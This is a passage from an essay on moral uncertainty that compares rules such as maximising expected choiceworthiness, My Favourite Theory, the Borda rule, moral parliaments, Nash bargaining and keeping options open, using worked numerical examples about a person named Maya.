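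Now suppose you toss a coin and choose between L and M if it lands heads, but get N if it lands tails. Planning to choose L gives average gains of 2 and 7, with a product of 14. Planning to choose M gives 5 and 5.5, with a product of 27.5. To maximize the product, you should therefore plan on M before the toss but choose L after heads, although you have learned nothing about ethics. A weighted sum with fixed weights cannot produce this reversal.

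The number of decisions the representatives consider at once also matters. Kaczmarek and colleagues discuss an objection from the philosophers Hilary Greaves and Owen Cotton-Barratt in which Jenny has equal credence in a utilitarian theory and a common-sense one. She must choose whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to give a million dollars to homeless people or to preventing human extinction. On the utilitarian theory, killing one is slightly better and preventing extinction is much better. On the common-sense theory, letting two die is much better and helping the homeless is slightly better.

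Suppose "slightly" means 1 and "much" means 10. If the representatives bargain over each choice separately, neither will concede, so a coin toss decides each choice and the expected value is 5.5 on each theory. If they bargain over both choices together, they agree to let two die and fund the prevention of extinction, a combination worth 10 on each theory.

Kaczmarek and colleagues reply that the representatives should bargain over whatever plans the person can decide on now. Jenny can easily decide both matters at once, but nobody can plan a whole life. This is a reasonable way to set the size of a decision, but it doesn't remove the reversal between L and M.

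Gustafsson gives a related argument against rules that avoid comparisons between theories. Suppose you have a credence of 0.5 in each of two theories, and a new argument is about to raise your credence in one of them to 0.6. Whichever theory it favours, you will then choose between a bold option, worth 5 on the favoured theory and 1 on the other, and a safe option, worth 4 on both. My Favourite Theory, the Borda rule and variance voting over the available options all recommend the bold option, because without comparisons between theories they can't weigh its gain of one unit on the favoured theory against its loss of three on the other.

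If the first theory is true, there is a 0.6 chance that the argument will favour it. On that theory, always choosing boldly is worth 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4, while always choosing safely is worth 4. The figures are the same on the second theory. So these rules lead you to a plan that is worse on both theories.

Parliaments and lottery tickets have the same problem if you settle each choice as it comes. The 60 delegates on the favoured side expect 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 4 = 4.6 from the lottery, so they won't accept a safe option worth 4, and the bold option wins the vote. Bargaining over the whole plan at the start would produce the safe options, but only if you stick to the agreement after hearing the new argument. Gustafsson objects that this means ignoring moral evidence and giving one moment special authority.

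A weighted sum avoids the trap as long as the exchange rate between the theories never changes. If one unit on the first theory always counts the same as one unit on the second, the bold option scores 3.4 and the safe option 4. Gustafsson thinks any exchange rate is arbitrary, but he also thinks averaging with an arbitrary rate may be the best we can do. By that standard, equal weights are crude but better than they seem, as long as Maya picks her units once and keeps them.

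### Keeping options open

Maya can't score a theory she hasn't thought of, but she can avoid choices that would be hard to reverse if she came to believe one. A farmer who is unsure about the moral status of animals can postpone slaughtering a pig but can't undo it. Maya has a reason to keep the promise because her friend is moving only once, while the food bank needs volunteers every week.

One advantage of the rule over adding "none of the above" to the sum is that Maya doesn't need to know what a new theory will favour. Harry couldn't tell whether unknown theories would favour the meat or the vegetables, but Maya will use the extra option only if it then seems better to her. Having the option can't make things worse by her later judgment, though it can by her present judgment if her later views are mistaken.

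However, keeping an option open can mean giving up some value now. If Maya gives up $g$ to keep an option open, and there is a probability $\pi$ that she will later want it and gain $B$ from having it, the option is worth keeping when $\pi B>g$. By her present credences, keeping the promise gives up 2.4. If she thinks there is a 5% chance that she will be glad she kept it, the gain would have to be more than 48. She can't estimate $B$ for a theory that nobody has formulated, so she can only judge whether 2.4 is a small enough loss to accept without knowing $B$.

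The losses from waiting also add up. Suppose Maya has savings to give away and keeps waiting for a better theory. If the chance of finding one is the same every year, the case for waiting is as strong in the tenth year as in the first, so she will never give anything unless she sets a deadline.

It also isn't always clear which option is reversible. A friend can forgive a broken promise, but the hunger of someone who doesn't eat on Saturday can't be undone. To decide which loss is more final, Maya has to use her own moral judgment, which she was trying not to rely on.

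| Rule | What Maya does | Where the weights or shares come from | Relies on a listed theory being correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEC | Food bank | Credences and a common scale | Yes |
| My Favourite Theory | Food bank | Credences | Yes |
| Borda rule | Food bank | Credences and rankings | Yes |
| Variance voting, Saturday's options | Food bank | Credences and spreads | Yes |
| Equal weights | Split day | A common scale | No |
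| Misspecification aversion, theories as states | Any of the three, depending on $\lambda$ | Credences, a common scale and $\lambda$ | Yes |
| Several normalisations | Food bank with three, split day with four | Credences | Yes |
| Parliament | Split day | Credences | Only to justify the shares |
| Nash bargaining | Split day | Credences | Only to justify the shares |
| Keeping options open | Keep the promise | A view about what is reversible | No |

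The first four rules all recommend that Maya go to the food bank, but their agreement adds little evidence for that choice because they all use the same credence of 0.6. If that credence fell to 0.45, MEC would recommend the split day and the other three would recommend keeping her promise.
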